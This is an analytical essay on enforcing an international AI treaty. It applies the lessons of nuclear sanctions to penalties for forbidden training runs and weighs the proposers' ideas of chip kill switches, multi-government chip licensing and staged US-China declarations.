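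A forbidden AI model might give the United States something it wanted to buy, which India's nuclear test did not. The model could design drugs, find flaws in software or help an ally's army, and if a treaty had frozen progress elsewhere, nobody could lawfully build a rival to it. In the inequality used for the commitment problem, the sender keeps the penalty while R, the value of its reputation for punishing, exceeds T + V, the trade and help it forgoes. Suppose R is 10, T is 4 and V is 3, so the penalty holds at first. If V rises by 2 a year as the violator finds more uses for the model, T + V reaches 11 after two years and the sender lifts the penalty. The model's abilities could also frighten the sender enough to keep the penalty, but the fear might grow along with the model's usefulness, and the ministries that feared the model would not be the ones that wanted to use it.

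The rule might also change while a penalty is in force. Finke expects an agreement to raise its training limit in steps as the risks become better understood. If the limit rose from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, a state under penalty for a run of 10^25 would be punished for something its neighbours could now do legally, and its friends would have a strong argument for relief. A treaty could counter that argument by stating in advance that a higher limit does not excuse earlier breaches, much as the American waiver for India covered only conduct up to a fixed date.

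### How the proposers answer

Barnett, who also worked on Scher's draft, accepts that leaders may be unwilling to commit to harsh enforcement and that a treaty without it would deter too little. But he thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to punish others. Scher and colleagues similarly think that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including the violator's friends, so no government could gain by excusing the violation.

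This is the best reason to think that an AI penalty would outlast the sanctions on India and Pakistan. American officials never believed that a Pakistani bomb would destroy the United States. In the contest over the courted state, a belief like the one Scher describes would move both leaders from the first column of the table to the second. But that belief has to last long after the treaty is signed. A government might join after a frightening accident, restrain its companies for five years without another, and then have to decide whether to penalize a partner whose forbidden model had harmed nobody. The leaders who signed might also have left office, and in the data on past sanctions, a change of leader made capitulation more likely.

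Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties can fail. They note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they would require a state to give up its chips before it leaves. For governments that want stronger guarantees, they suggest three kinds of advance commitment. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters. New chips could carry locks that need regular approval from several governments, so a state that broke away could no longer use them once the approvals stopped. Or members could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

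All of these would make patience matter less. Under the licensing scheme, a penalty would begin if one government did nothing, and would end only with the agreement of every approving government. That would work much better against a small partner or a courted state than sanctions that governments have to keep renewing. The United States and China would be far harder to persuade to accept the scheme for themselves, since each would be giving a rival the power to shut down data centres its economy relied on, possibly by mistake or during an unrelated crisis. The paper's own draft leaves these devices out and keeps to "minimal deterrence methods".

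Scher and colleagues also respond to the objection that a violator could move too fast for any penalty. If governments destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to prepare a breach. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips for permitted uses and rely on inspectors and the will to enforce, but they admit this balance may be wrong. Much therefore depends on the Protective Actions, which could stop a run before it finished. It is doubtful that governments would bomb a partner's data centre over a run that might prove harmless, and very hard to believe that they would bomb a nuclear power's.

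They concede that no political will for such a treaty existed in 2025, and they propose to build it in stages. The first would include a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, pledging to avoid certain uses of AI and not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The Shenzhen talks on guardrails and human control come close to the start of that stage. Such a declaration would let the two governments practise responding to small breaches before they had to punish a large one, but it would also show other states how much each was willing to overlook.
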